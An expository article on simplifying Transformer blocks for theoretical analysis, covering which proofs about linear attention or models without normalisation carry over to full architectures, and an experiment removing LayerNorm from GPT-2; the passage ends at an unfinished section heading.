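# Removing normalisation, softmax and ReLU from Transformers for theoretical analysis, and when the simplified models can be trusted

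## The parts of a Transformer block and what it means to remove one

A Transformer is a neural network that represents each token in a sequence (a word, a fragment of a word or a patch of an image) as a vector and updates those vectors through a stack of similar blocks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models are based on it. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token on its own. Residual connections add each layer's output to its input, and normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size.

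People who want to prove theorems about Transformers rarely work with all of these parts. They usually drop the normalisation, replace the softmax in attention with something linear, and simplify or delete the feed-forward layer. Below, the "full architecture" is a Transformer with softmax attention, normalisation, residual connections and nonlinear feed-forward layers. A "relaxed model" is one in which a theorist has removed or replaced at least one of these parts. A conclusion "transfers" if it holds for the full architecture as well as for the relaxed model in which it was proved. Whether it transfers depends on which part was removed or replaced and on what the author meant by the change, which varies between papers.

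### The block in formulas

Write $x_1,\dots,x_L$ for the token vectors that enter a block, where $L$ is the prompt length and each vector has $d$ coordinates. The attention layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i,\qquad k_i = W_K x_i,\qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The inner product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key measures how well the two match. The value is the content that token $j$ contributes if they do. The attention score is this inner product, which the full architecture divides by the square root of the number $d_k$ of coordinates in a key:

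$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Vaswani and colleagues added the divisor because the inner product of two random vectors, with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, has variance $d_k$. They suspected that large scores push softmax into regions where its gradient nearly vanishes. Softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the values:

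$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{s_{i\ell}}},\qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. The division that makes the weights add up to 1 is called softmax normalisation, and it is a different operation from the normalisation of token vectors. Language models also apply a causal mask, which sets the scores of later tokens to $-\infty$ so that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

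A real attention layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own smaller matrices. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$. The original model had 8 heads of 64 coordinates each, for token vectors of 512. Theorists often keep a single head. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of recipes for building Transformers by hand, that single-head layers can reproduce a multi-head layer and that $W_O$ adds no expressive power. The simplification therefore doesn't limit what Transformers can compute, though it may change how they train.

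Because each layer adds its output to its input, every token carries a running sum through the network, the residual stream. Normalisation acts on this stream or on a copy of it. The two common kinds are

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma,\qquad \text{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_m x_m^2}.$$

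Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's $d$ coordinates, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ are learned, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm on the hypothesis that LayerNorm works because it rescales vectors, and that subtracting the mean contributes little. Apart from the bias, LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same output for vectors whose mean is zero. Most open-weight language models since 2023 use RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), which lists the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

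The placement of normalisation also matters. If $F$ stands for either sublayer (attention or feed-forward), the original post-norm block computes $\text{Norm}(x+F(x))$, while the pre-norm block computes $x+F(\text{Norm}(x))$, with one more normalisation at the end of the network. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed that gradients at the start of training neither explode nor vanish in the pre-norm version, which is now the usual choice. Post-norm normalises the residual stream itself after every sublayer, whereas pre-norm normalises only the copy that the sublayer reads, so the stream can grow. *Peri-LN* (2025) describes a third placement, on both the input and the output of the sublayer. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a comparison of technical reports on open-weight models, reports that OLMo 2 normalises the output of each sublayer instead of its input, and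 that both OLMo 2 and Qwen3 also normalise queries and keys. A theorist who removes "the normalisation" may therefore be removing one operation per sublayer or several.

The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, consists in its original form of two matrices with a nonlinearity between them:

$$\text{FF}(x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2,\qquad \text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

GELU is a smooth alternative, $\text{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested layers that multiply two projections of the input together. The variant that caught on is SwiGLU:

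$$\text{FF}(x) = W_2\big(\text{Swish}(Wx)\odot Vx\big),\qquad \text{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

SwiGLU has three matrices, so Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third to keep the comparison fair. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Deleting the Swish function from SwiGLU leaves the product of $Wx$ and $Vx$, which is quadratic in $x$, so the layer is still nonlinear. Shazeer also tested this "bilinear" layer.

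### One pass with numbers

We follow the third of three two-dimensional tokens, $x_1=(2,2)$, $x_2=(1,-1)$ and $x_3=(1,7)$, through a pre-norm block with RMSNorm and one attention head. To keep the arithmetic short, we set the gain to 1 and $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ to the identity matrix.

The root mean squares of the tokens are 2, 1 and 5, so the normalised tokens are $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(0.2,1.4)$. (LayerNorm would not suit this example because in two dimensions, with unit gain, no bias and $\varepsilon=0$, it sends every vector with unequal coordinates to either $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$.) The third token's query has inner products 1.6, −1.2 and 2.0 with the three keys. Dividing these by $\sqrt2$ gives the scores 1.13, −0.85 and 1.41. Their exponentials are 3.10, 0.43 and 4.11, which sum to 7.64, so the attention weights are 0.406, 0.056 and 0.538. The weighted average of the values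 is $(0.57,1.10)$. The residual connection adds this to the original $x_3$, not to its normalised copy, which gives $(1.57,8.10)$.

The feed-forward layer comes next. The new vector has root mean square 5.84 and normalises to $(0.27,1.39)$. Suppose the layer has two hidden units, which compute the difference $a-b$ and the sum $a+b$ of the two coordinates, and let $W_2$ be the identity. The difference and sum are −1.12 and 1.66. ReLU replaces the first with 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the layer outputs $(0,1.66)$. Adding this to the stream gives the block's output for the third token, $(1.57,9.76)$.

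### What blocks a proof

Softmax ties all the tokens together through its denominator. Delete token 2 from the example, and the weights on tokens 1 and 3 rise from 0.406 and 0.538 to 0.430 and 0.570, although neither score has changed. In derivatives,

$$\frac{\partial\alpha_{ij}}{\partial s_{i\ell}}=\alpha_{ij}\,(\mathbf 1[j=\ell]-\alpha_{i\ell}),$$

so each weight responds to every score in its row. This hurts most when a theorist wants to average over random prompts, as almost any analysis of training requires. The average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages, and for softmax it seldom has a closed form. With raw scores as weights the output is a polynomial in the tokens, and its average needs only the moments of the data.

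Normalisation also involves a division, this time by a quantity that depends on a single token. Double $x_3$ to $(2,14)$ and its normalised copy is still $(0.2,1.4)$, so the attention layer writes exactly the same update into a stream that is now twice as long. The derivative of RMSNorm with unit gain is

$$\frac{1}{\text{RMS}(x)}\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{d\,\text{RMS}(x)^2}\right),$$

a matrix of the kind that Zhang and Sennrich found inside the gradient of the weights. It changes with $x$, it cancels any change along the direction of $x$ itself, and it grows without limit as $x$ shrinks. LayerNorm is just as touchy near vectors whose coordinates are all equal. With $\varepsilon=0$ it sends $(1,\,1.001)$ to $(-1,1)$ and $(1.001,\,1)$ to $(1,-1)$. In the language of analysis, it is not Lipschitz: no constant bounds how much the output can move per unit of movement in the input. Yang and colleagues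 note that a positive $\varepsilon$ restores the property. Arguments that follow a small perturbation through many layers usually need such a constant. There is some compensation. As *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves, the output always lies on an ellipsoid that the learned parameters fix, so normalisation gives a bound on size even while it wrecks the algebra.

ReLU causes a different problem. It is Lipschitz and piecewise linear, but it has a kink at zero, and the input determines which hidden units are on. In the example the first unit is off and the second is on, and for every input with that pattern the layer is the linear map $(a,b)\mapsto(0,a+b)$. For the input $(1,-1)$, the first unit is on and the second is exactly at the kink, where ReLU has no derivative. A layer with $m$ hidden units can have up to $2^m$ such patterns, and training moves the boundaries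 between them. GELU and Swish remove the kinks, but the layer's slope still depends on the input. With GELU, the first unit in the example would output −0.15 instead of 0.

### Five things "removing" can mean

Some parts of a Transformer block can be removed without changing what it computes. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) folds the RMSNorm gain into the weight matrix that follows it when writing out the Llama block. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that LayerNorm's mean subtraction, gain and bias also fold into neighbouring layers. The division does not fold, so arguments about removing normalisation are about the division. "Removing" it can mean at least five different operations, and the same five apply to softmax and ReLU.

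A researcher can train a network without the component from the start. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Linear Attention Is (Maybe) All You Need (to Understand Transformer Optimization)*, training small Transformers with no softmax or feed-forward layers on in-context linear regression. In this task, each prompt contains example pairs from a freshly drawn linear rule, and the network must predict the label of a new input. The weights of such a network can adapt to the missing component throughout training. If the network learns the task, then learning that task at that size is possible without the component, but the experiment doesn't show what an ordinary network uses the component for.

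Replacing the component with a fixed linear map after training addresses that question more directly. Baroni and colleagues took GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, and replaced each token's own standard deviation with one constant, the average over many tokens:

$$\text{FakeLN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

Converting every normalisation at once ruins the model, so they converted one at a time and trained the model a little further after each step. Their success shows only that a trained network can work without LayerNorm, because LayerNorm had already done whatever it does to stabilise training. The extra training also changed the other weights, so the final model is similar to the original but differs by more than the missing LayerNorm.

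Some methods replace a component with a different nonlinearity. Dynamic Tanh, which Baroni and colleagues discuss as an alternative to their own method, replaces normalisation with $\tanh(\alpha x)$, applied to each coordinate separately. This removes one obstacle to analysis, because no coordinate now depends on the size of the others. But the function is still nonlinear, so it doesn't help with a proof that requires linearity. It is therefore useful to check which property of the old component blocked the proof, and whether the new one lacks it.

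The fourth operation changes only the calculation, not the network. Researchers who want to know how much one layer contributes to the output often record the normalisation's divisor on a given input and then treat it as a constant, which makes the contributions add up. This can mislead, as the worked example shows. The attention layer wrote $(0.57,1.10)$ into the stream, so dividing by the recorded 5.84 gives an estimate that it added $(0.10,0.19)$ to the vector that the feed-forward layer reads. That vector is $(0.27,1.39)$ with the attention layer and would have been $(0.20,1.40)$ without it, so the true effect is $(0.07,-0.01)$. The estimate has the wrong sign in the second coordinate because it ignores that the write also lengthened the vector and so increased the divisor. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that this kind of estimate missed the true direct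 effect by about half its size on average. Freezing a divisor also does not show that the network could work without it.

A theorist can also take a limit in which the component drops out. Divide all scores by a temperature $\tau$ and let $\tau$ go to zero, and softmax puts its whole weight on the highest score. The exponentials and the denominator vanish from the analysis, and hard attention, a simple selection rule, takes their place. Such a limit is only as good as its rate. Yang and colleagues give a bound for the case where the highest score exceeds every other by more than $\gamma$ (here a gap between scores, not a gain). At temperature $\tau$ the soft and hard weights then differ, in total absolute value, by at most

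$$2L\,e^{-\gamma/\tau}.$$

The gap in the worked example is about 0.28. At $\tau=1$ the bound is 4.5, which is uninformative because two sets of weights can differ by at most 2. At $\tau=0.05$ it is 0.02. Because the bound also grows with $L$, the temperature has to fall roughly as $1/\log L$ to hold the bound steady as prompts get longer. At the opposite extreme, where all scores shrink towards zero, every weight tends to $1/L$.

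### Two meanings of "linear attention"

The phrase "linear attention" names different things in theory papers and in engineering papers, and a reader who misses this will misjudge the evidence for both. Theorists usually mean linear self-attention, which uses the raw scores as weights, with no exponential and no division by their sum:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j (q_i^\top k_j)\,v_j.$$

"Linear" here means that the attention weights depend linearly on the scores. The output is cubic in the tokens, since the query, key and value are each linear in them. Authors often simplify further. Ahn and colleagues, for example, merge the query and key matrices into one.

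Engineers mean that the cost of computation grows linearly with prompt length, where softmax attention's grows quadratically. The standard construction is kernelised attention, from Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*:

$$\text{output}_i=\frac{\phi(q_i)^\top\sum_j\phi(k_j)v_j^\top}{\phi(q_i)^\top\sum_j\phi(k_j)}.$$

The feature map $\phi$ acts on queries and keys separately, so the network can compute both sums once and reuse them for every query. Katharopoulos and colleagues chose $\phi(z)=\text{elu}(z)+1$ for each coordinate, which equals $z+1$ for positive $z$ and $e^z$ otherwise. This makes all weights positive, and the denominator still makes them sum to 1. No $\phi$ with finitely many coordinates reproduces softmax exactly, because representing the exponential takes infinitely many.

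On the three tokens of the worked example, with the scores of linear self-attention divided by $\sqrt2$ as before, the mechanisms compare as follows.

| Attention for the third token | Weights on tokens 1, 2, 3 | Sum of weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.406, 0.056, 0.538 | 1 | (0.57, 1.10) |
| Kernelised, elu + 1 | 0.407, 0.186, 0.407 | 1 | (0.67, 0.79) |
| Linear self-attention | 1.13, −0.85, 1.41 | 1.70 | (0.57, 3.96) |

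Kernelised attention still averages the tokens' values, but less sharply than softmax. Linear self-attention gives token 2 a negative weight, and its weights have no fixed total. Removing token 2 leaves the other two weights unchanged at 1.13 and 1.41, which is the independence theorists want. Kernelised attention keeps the denominator that blocks proofs about softmax, so a theorem about raw scores does not apply to it.

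More recent efficient models have moved further away. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, describe what the plain additive form gives up: it neither normalises per query nor sharpens the weights, and since it compresses the whole past into one matrix of fixed size, associations between keys and values interfere as they pile up. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, start from the recurrence that remains when one strips kernelised attention of its feature map and denominator. This is the theorists' linear self-attention with a causal mask, and they report that it trails Transformers in language modelling by a large margin. Their own model, Gated DeltaNet, updates a memory matrix $S_t$ at each token by

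$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}\big(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^\top\big)+\beta_t v_tk_t^\top,\qquad \text{output}_t=S_tq_t.$$

The input-dependent gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the whole memory. The bracketed term partly erases what the memory held under the current key, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the new value is written. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) describes a layer that surrounds this recurrence with short convolutions, a SiLU nonlinearity (the same function as Swish), scaling of queries and keys to unit length, and an RMSNorm before the output projection. So what engineers call "linear attention" can contain several of the operations that theorists adopt linear self-attention to avoid.

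Linear attention also tends to be used alongside softmax layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) uses "linear attention" for any layer that keeps a fixed-size memory, including the state-space model Mamba-2. It studies released hybrids such as Qwen3.5, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax layer. When the prompt lists pairs of words and asks for the partner of one of them, the linear layers build the query and a softmax layer looks up the answer. Removing only the first linear layer reduces accuracy to 0.05 or less. But because these linear layers are gated, normalised and used alongside softmax layers, their usefulness is not evidence that raw-score attention is a fair stand-in for the full architecture.

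## Deciding what the simplified model has to preserve

Anyone who builds a simplified model has to choose early which properties of the full architecture to preserve, because no simplified model preserves them all. The choice depends on the claim the model is meant to support. Theory papers about Transformers mostly make five kinds of claims.

| Kind of claim | Typical form | What the relaxed model has to preserve |
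|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some setting of the weights computes a given function | The set of functions that the weights can reach |
| Training | Gradient descent from a given start reaches a given solution | The loss and its gradients along the path that training takes |
| Error | Error falls at a given rate with more training data or longer prompts | How outputs vary from sample to sample, and how large the class of functions is |
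| Depth | Token vectors or gradients grow, shrink or align over many layers | What each layer does to the length and direction of a vector |
| Algorithm | A trained network solves its task by a particular procedure | The computation inside the trained network as well as its outputs |

A simplified model can work for one of these and be useless for another. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* made a claim about depth by comparing gradients in pre-norm and post-norm networks at the start of training, and nobody could check that claim in a model without normalisation. But many results about representation need no normalisation.

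Proving that a simplified model can represent an algorithm does not show that trained networks run it. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved that one linear self-attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. The title is a claim about the algorithm that trained networks run, so they also needed experiments. They trained small linear self-attention networks on in-context linear regression and found that a single layer's predictions matched those of the layer constructed in the proof almost perfectly, as did its weights after a correction for scale. They expected these findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

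A proof about the minimum of the loss establishes more than a proof that suitable weights exist, but less than a proof that training finds them. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) studies Transformers that estimate future rewards from a record of past states and rewards. It proves that one global minimiser of the training loss makes the network run temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects each estimate using the next one. No other weights achieve a lower loss, but gradient descent could still stop before reaching a global minimum, or reach another minimiser that doesn't work the same way.

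Claims about a model's error often leave out training as well. In *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026) proved that a Transformer with on the order of $\log n$ parameters can predict new values of a smooth function of $d$ variables from $n$ examples in its prompt. Its mean squared error is of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $\alpha$ measures the function's smoothness, and no method has a better worst-case rate. For $\alpha=2$ and a single variable, the error falls as $n^{-4/5}$. The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest error on the training prompts, which they acknowledge is usually intractable.

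### What transfers and what does not

A simplified model is a special case of the full architecture if some setting of the full architecture's weights reproduces it exactly. A Transformer without feed-forward layers is an example. If $W_2$ and $b_2$ are zero, each feed-forward layer outputs zero and the residual connection passes each token on unchanged. The full architecture can therefore do anything the simplified model can. But a result showing that the simplified model cannot do something does not carry over, because the full architecture may be able to do it with other weights.

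The gradient-descent construction is an example of a possibility result that survives. Start a linear predictor at zero and take one step of size $\eta$ on its squared error over $N$ examples. Its prediction for a new input $x_q$ is then

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (x_i^\top x_q)\,y_i .$$

This is linear self-attention with the inputs as keys, the labels as values and $x_q$ as the query. Adding feed-forward layers can't remove this ability, since their weights can be set so that the layers have no effect.

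An impossibility result for a simplified model can fail when the removed component is restored. Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025), in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, proved that no stack of linear self-attention layers, however deep, beats the best linear predictor on a nonlinear rule. In their set-up the query is not among the keys, so each layer acts on the query's token as a linear map whose coefficients come from the examples, and a chain of linear maps is still linear. If the rule is $y=x^2$ and $x$ is standard normal, the best linear predictor is the constant 1. Its mean squared error is 2, and no number of layers or examples can bring the model's error below that. Sun and colleagues then put a bilinear feed-forward layer in front of a single attention layer. This layer can supply $x^2$ as an extra coordinate. The rule is linear in that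 coordinate, and the error falls towards zero as the prompt grows. The first result therefore does not show that Transformers cannot learn nonlinear rules in context.

Softmax is more awkward to replace, because linear self-attention, whose weights have no fixed total, is not a special case of softmax attention. Two softmax heads can approximate it better than one. For small scores $e^s\approx 1+s$, so if one head has scores $s$ and the other $-s$, subtracting their outputs cancels the constant term. Von Oswald and colleagues found this arrangement in the weights of trained two-head layers. A single softmax head could not match one gradient step. Two-head layers did much better, but training them to the same loss was still difficult.

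Even in theory the cancellation is incomplete, since the two heads have different denominators. After rescaling, the pair computes to first order

$$\sum_j (s_{ij}-\bar s_i)\,v_j,$$

where $\bar s_i$ is the query's mean score. This equals linear self-attention only if the mean score is zero or the values sum to zero. For the three tokens of the worked example it gives $(-0.68,3.17)$, where linear self-attention gives $(0.57,3.96)$. A possibility result for linear self-attention therefore needs an approximation argument before it says anything about softmax.

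An impossibility result for a simplified model can also fail to hold for the original. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses heads whose queries, keys and values are single numbers. With linear self-attention, such a head outputs $q_i\sum_j k_jv_j$, so every token receives the same summary of the prompt, multiplied by its own query, whereas a softmax head can retrieve a different summary for each query. An argument that a network needs many layers because each one passes on so little information therefore does not carry over to softmax, although depth still helped in the paper's softmax versions.

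Even exact containment doesn't guarantee that a claim about training carries over from the relaxed model to the full architecture. The extra weights may let gradient descent keep lowering the loss where the relaxed model gets stuck, so a proof that training fails may not apply to the full network. They may also lead gradient descent to bad solutions that the relaxed model doesn't have, so a proof that training succeeds may not apply either. Starting the full network at the relaxed model does not help much. If $W_2$ starts at zero, gradient descent moves it away from zero as soon as that lowers the loss, and the relaxed model then no longer describes the full network.

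Error claims have a similar weakness. The full architecture can achieve an error at least as low as any of its special cases can, but it can need more data to do so because it represents a larger class of functions.

### Four kinds of justification

A paper can defend its simplified model in four ways. The simplest is containment, which means proving that the simplified model is an exact special case of the full architecture. This shows that the full architecture can do anything the simplified model can, but it doesn't show what the full architecture can't do, how it behaves in training or how much data it needs. The result also holds only for the architecture used in the proof, so a construction without normalisation needs a further argument if the full architecture normalises every token.

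The next possibility is approximation with an error bound, which supports the claim "can do X to within $\varepsilon$", provided that later layers do not magnify the error. Ching and colleagues use linear self-attention in their proofs for simplicity and state that the proofs extend, with minor changes, to softmax or ReLU attention, because both can approximate linear attention. This is the right kind of justification for their theorem, which combines the existence of a good network with a bound on the size of the class that contains it. However, they cap the size of every weight, and the cap must be high enough for the two-head approximation, which works with small scores and so needs large weights elsewhere to scale the result back up.

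A bound on outputs does not bound gradients. The function $0.01\sin(10000x)$ stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope reaches 100. A result about how a relaxed model trains therefore doesn't carry over to another model just because their outputs are close.

A limit theorem can justify applying results from a simplified model to the original. Boursier and Boyer (2025) proved in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* that both the outputs and the gradients of a softmax layer approach those of linear attention as prompts of centred Gaussian tokens get longer, so some results about training linear attention carry over to softmax attention. Such a theorem supports conclusions only when its assumptions hold and the model is close enough to the limit. Without an explicit convergence rate, a reader can't tell whether a prompt of 1,000 tokens is long enough.

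The last of the four is measured agreement, which means training both models and comparing them. This supports claims only about the quantities measured, in the settings tested. It does not let theorems carry over from one model to the other, but it is the only one of the four that can be applied to real language models and real data without assumptions about either. In *In-context classification*, Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026) derived how a linear-attention classifier's error depends on prompt length and the number of training prompts. Their formulas closely matched trained linear-attention models, while softmax attention showed only qualitatively related behaviour. In their theory, a longer test prompt always reduces the error, but they identified this as a conclusion that should not be carried over from the linear model. They attribute it to linear attention dividing its sum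 by the prompt length, which averages out the noise.

### How recent papers defend linear attention

Linear self-attention is now common enough that some papers justify using it by citing others that do. Wang and colleagues observe that recent theory on in-context reinforcement learning replaces softmax with the identity, and do the same. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, call linear self-attention "a common proxy in theoretical analyses" and cite nine works. One of these, by Katharopoulos and colleagues, is about kernelised attention, which is a different mechanism. Precedent is a reasonable ground for using linear self-attention when the aim is to produce results that others can compare with their own. But neither precedent nor more theorems about linear self-attention would be evidence that softmax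 attention behaves the same way.

More specific defences tend to rely on the same two studies, the one by von Oswald and colleagues and the optimisation study by Ahn and colleagues. The first supports a claim about representation and, for small networks on synthetic regression, a claim about the algorithm. It is a poor reference for the claim that dropping softmax is harmless, because its appendix describes the removal as "a major departure" from the Transformers in related work and reports that both softmax and LayerNorm reduced the agreement with gradient descent.

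In the second study, Ahn and colleagues found experimentally that small linear Transformers on regression tasks reproduce several known oddities of Transformer training, such as the advantage of the Adam optimiser over plain stochastic gradient descent. They wrote that these findings "currently lack a solid theoretical foundation" and that regression may not capture the features of language data. Their other reason for dropping softmax is that linear attention suits linear regression better. They cite the von Oswald appendix as showing that softmax attention with twice as many heads matches linear attention, but the appendix reports less than that. If the simplified model does better than the original on the test task, that may be a good reason to study linear attention, but it is an odd reason to treat it as representative, because it is a difference between the two models.

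Later papers cite these results to support other kinds of claims. Sun and colleagues call linear self-attention practically relevant because Ahn and colleagues found that its optimisation landscape "closely mirrors" that of full Transformers. This is a generous reading, since the two agreed on a handful of features. It matters little to Sun and colleagues' result, though, because the existence of a network that learns quadratic rules does not depend on the landscape.

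*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, justifies using linear attention by its tractability, a comparison with two softmax heads, faster training and similar training dynamics. One of its main results is that, in a two-layer linear Transformer in two dimensions with weights shared between layers, the matrix that minimises the loss gains a component that rotates the gradient once the prompt has at least 15 examples. This threshold depends on the exact form of the loss. Similar training curves and the comparison of heads don't establish where the minimum lies, so the result has been shown only for linear self-attention until someone looks for the same change with softmax.

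The widest gap between citation and claim is in Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*. They write that insights from linear self-attention extend to softmax Transformers, including insights about generalisation, and cite Ahn and colleagues, who varied the data and the depth but measured only optimisation. Their own theorems concern targets in which every token adds its influence to every other:

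$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{L} f(x_i,x_j)\,w_{x_j}.$$

They prove that one linear self-attention layer can represent such a target exactly, and that gradient descent finds suitable weights under certain conditions on the data. They also prove that these weights work at other prompt lengths if the training data is varied enough.

That last conclusion fails for softmax when the prompt consists of $L$ copies of one token whose influence on itself is not zero. The target grows in proportion to $L$, but softmax attention averages $L$ identical values and returns the same vector for every $L$. Normalisation, residual connections and feed-forward layers act on each token separately, so stacking more blocks does not make the output depend on $L$. Without position information or a special start token, the full architecture cannot fit this target at even two different lengths.

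## Removing layer normalisation from real networks

Baroni and colleagues turned every LayerNorm in GPT-2 into a linear map by fixing its divisor, the same change theorists make on paper when they drop normalisation from a model. Their results are the most direct evidence of how much a trained language model depends on the division. Experiments on training without normalisation give less support for dropping it.

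### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

With a constant divisor, long token vectors stay long. The three tokens of the worked example have root mean squares of 2, 1 and 5, which average 2.67. If we divide all three by 2.67, the third token's attention weights change from 0.41, 0.06 and 0.54 to 0.03, less than 0.01 and 0.96, so the token with the longest vector receives nearly all the attention. GPT-2 is vulnerable to the same problem, because the vector of the first token in a sequence is almost ten times as long as the others.

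Baroni and colleagues therefore made the change in stages. After a few steps of ordinary fine-tuning, they converted the normalisations before the feed-forward layers, from the first block to the last. They then converted those that feed queries and keys, then those that feed values, and finally the one before the output. In GPT-2 Small the first conversion came at step 20 and the last at step 104, with two or three steps between conversions and about half a million tokens per step. Each conversion fixed the divisor at the average standard deviation at that step.

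They also added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2\big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one token's vector just before the final normalisation, and $\hat\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma$ over the batch, excluding first tokens and end-of-text markers. The penalty pushes vectors towards a similar length, and when lengths hardly vary, dividing by a constant instead changes the model's output little. An earlier protocol without the penalty worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models.

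The converted network thus does some of LayerNorm's normalising itself. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in one early layer, while in the converted model it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. Baroni and colleagues saw this change even in runs without the penalty.

The table gives the cross-entropy loss on held-out text from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token.

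| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The converted models should be compared with models that kept LayerNorm and had the same number of fine-tuning steps, because fine-tuning on OpenWebText itself lowers the loss on OpenWebText. That is the only reason the converted models do better than the original ones. Removing LayerNorm raises GPT-2 XL's loss by 0.025 in this comparison, so the probability it gives to the correct token falls by about 2.5% on (geometric) average. This increase is about a sixth of the 0.144 improvement in loss from GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 XL.

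The gap stayed roughly constant with more fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm gives a small but persistent benefit. In their abstract, they go further and write that it "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". That claim is fair for the average loss on ordinary text but too strong for unusual text.

On the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, the converted GPT-2 XL has an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original. The median loss per token barely changes, at 1.09 against 1.01. Three of the 10,000 sequences cause the increase in the average. They contain characters such as tabs and form feeds in combinations that the fine-tuning data lacked, and the loss on some of their tokens reaches 5 million. When Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences with tokens absent from OpenWebText, removing layer normalisation increased the loss by only 0.025.

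### What else changed in the converted models

The clearest gain is in measuring what each part of the network contributes to the output. Direct logit attribution, which treats the recorded divisor as a constant, has an error of 49% in the original GPT-2 Small and 58% after fine-tuning with LayerNorm kept. Without LayerNorm the error is exactly zero, as it must be, because the final map is then linear and the effect of deleting a component equals its term in the sum.

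Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate what would happen if an internal vector from one prompt replaced the corresponding vector in another. Many people blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, but the errors were about the same size after removing LayerNorm. A model without normalisation is still far from linear because it keeps softmax and the feed-forward layers, and either can make a first-order estimate fail.

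The converted models were also too confident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. A few "confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward layer partly explain this. These neurons have large output weights but affect all the logits (the scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities) about equally. With LayerNorm, such a neuron can lengthen the vector being normalised, which increases the divisor and flattens the prediction. With a constant divisor, it can no longer flatten the prediction this way. Replacing the three strongest of these neurons with their average activity raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the converted one.

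So a model's mechanism can change even when its loss changes only slightly. Someone who uses a converted model to claim that GPT-2 runs a particular algorithm would need to check the original too, and the two models would give different results if the claim were about confidence.

### Fading normalisation out with a gate

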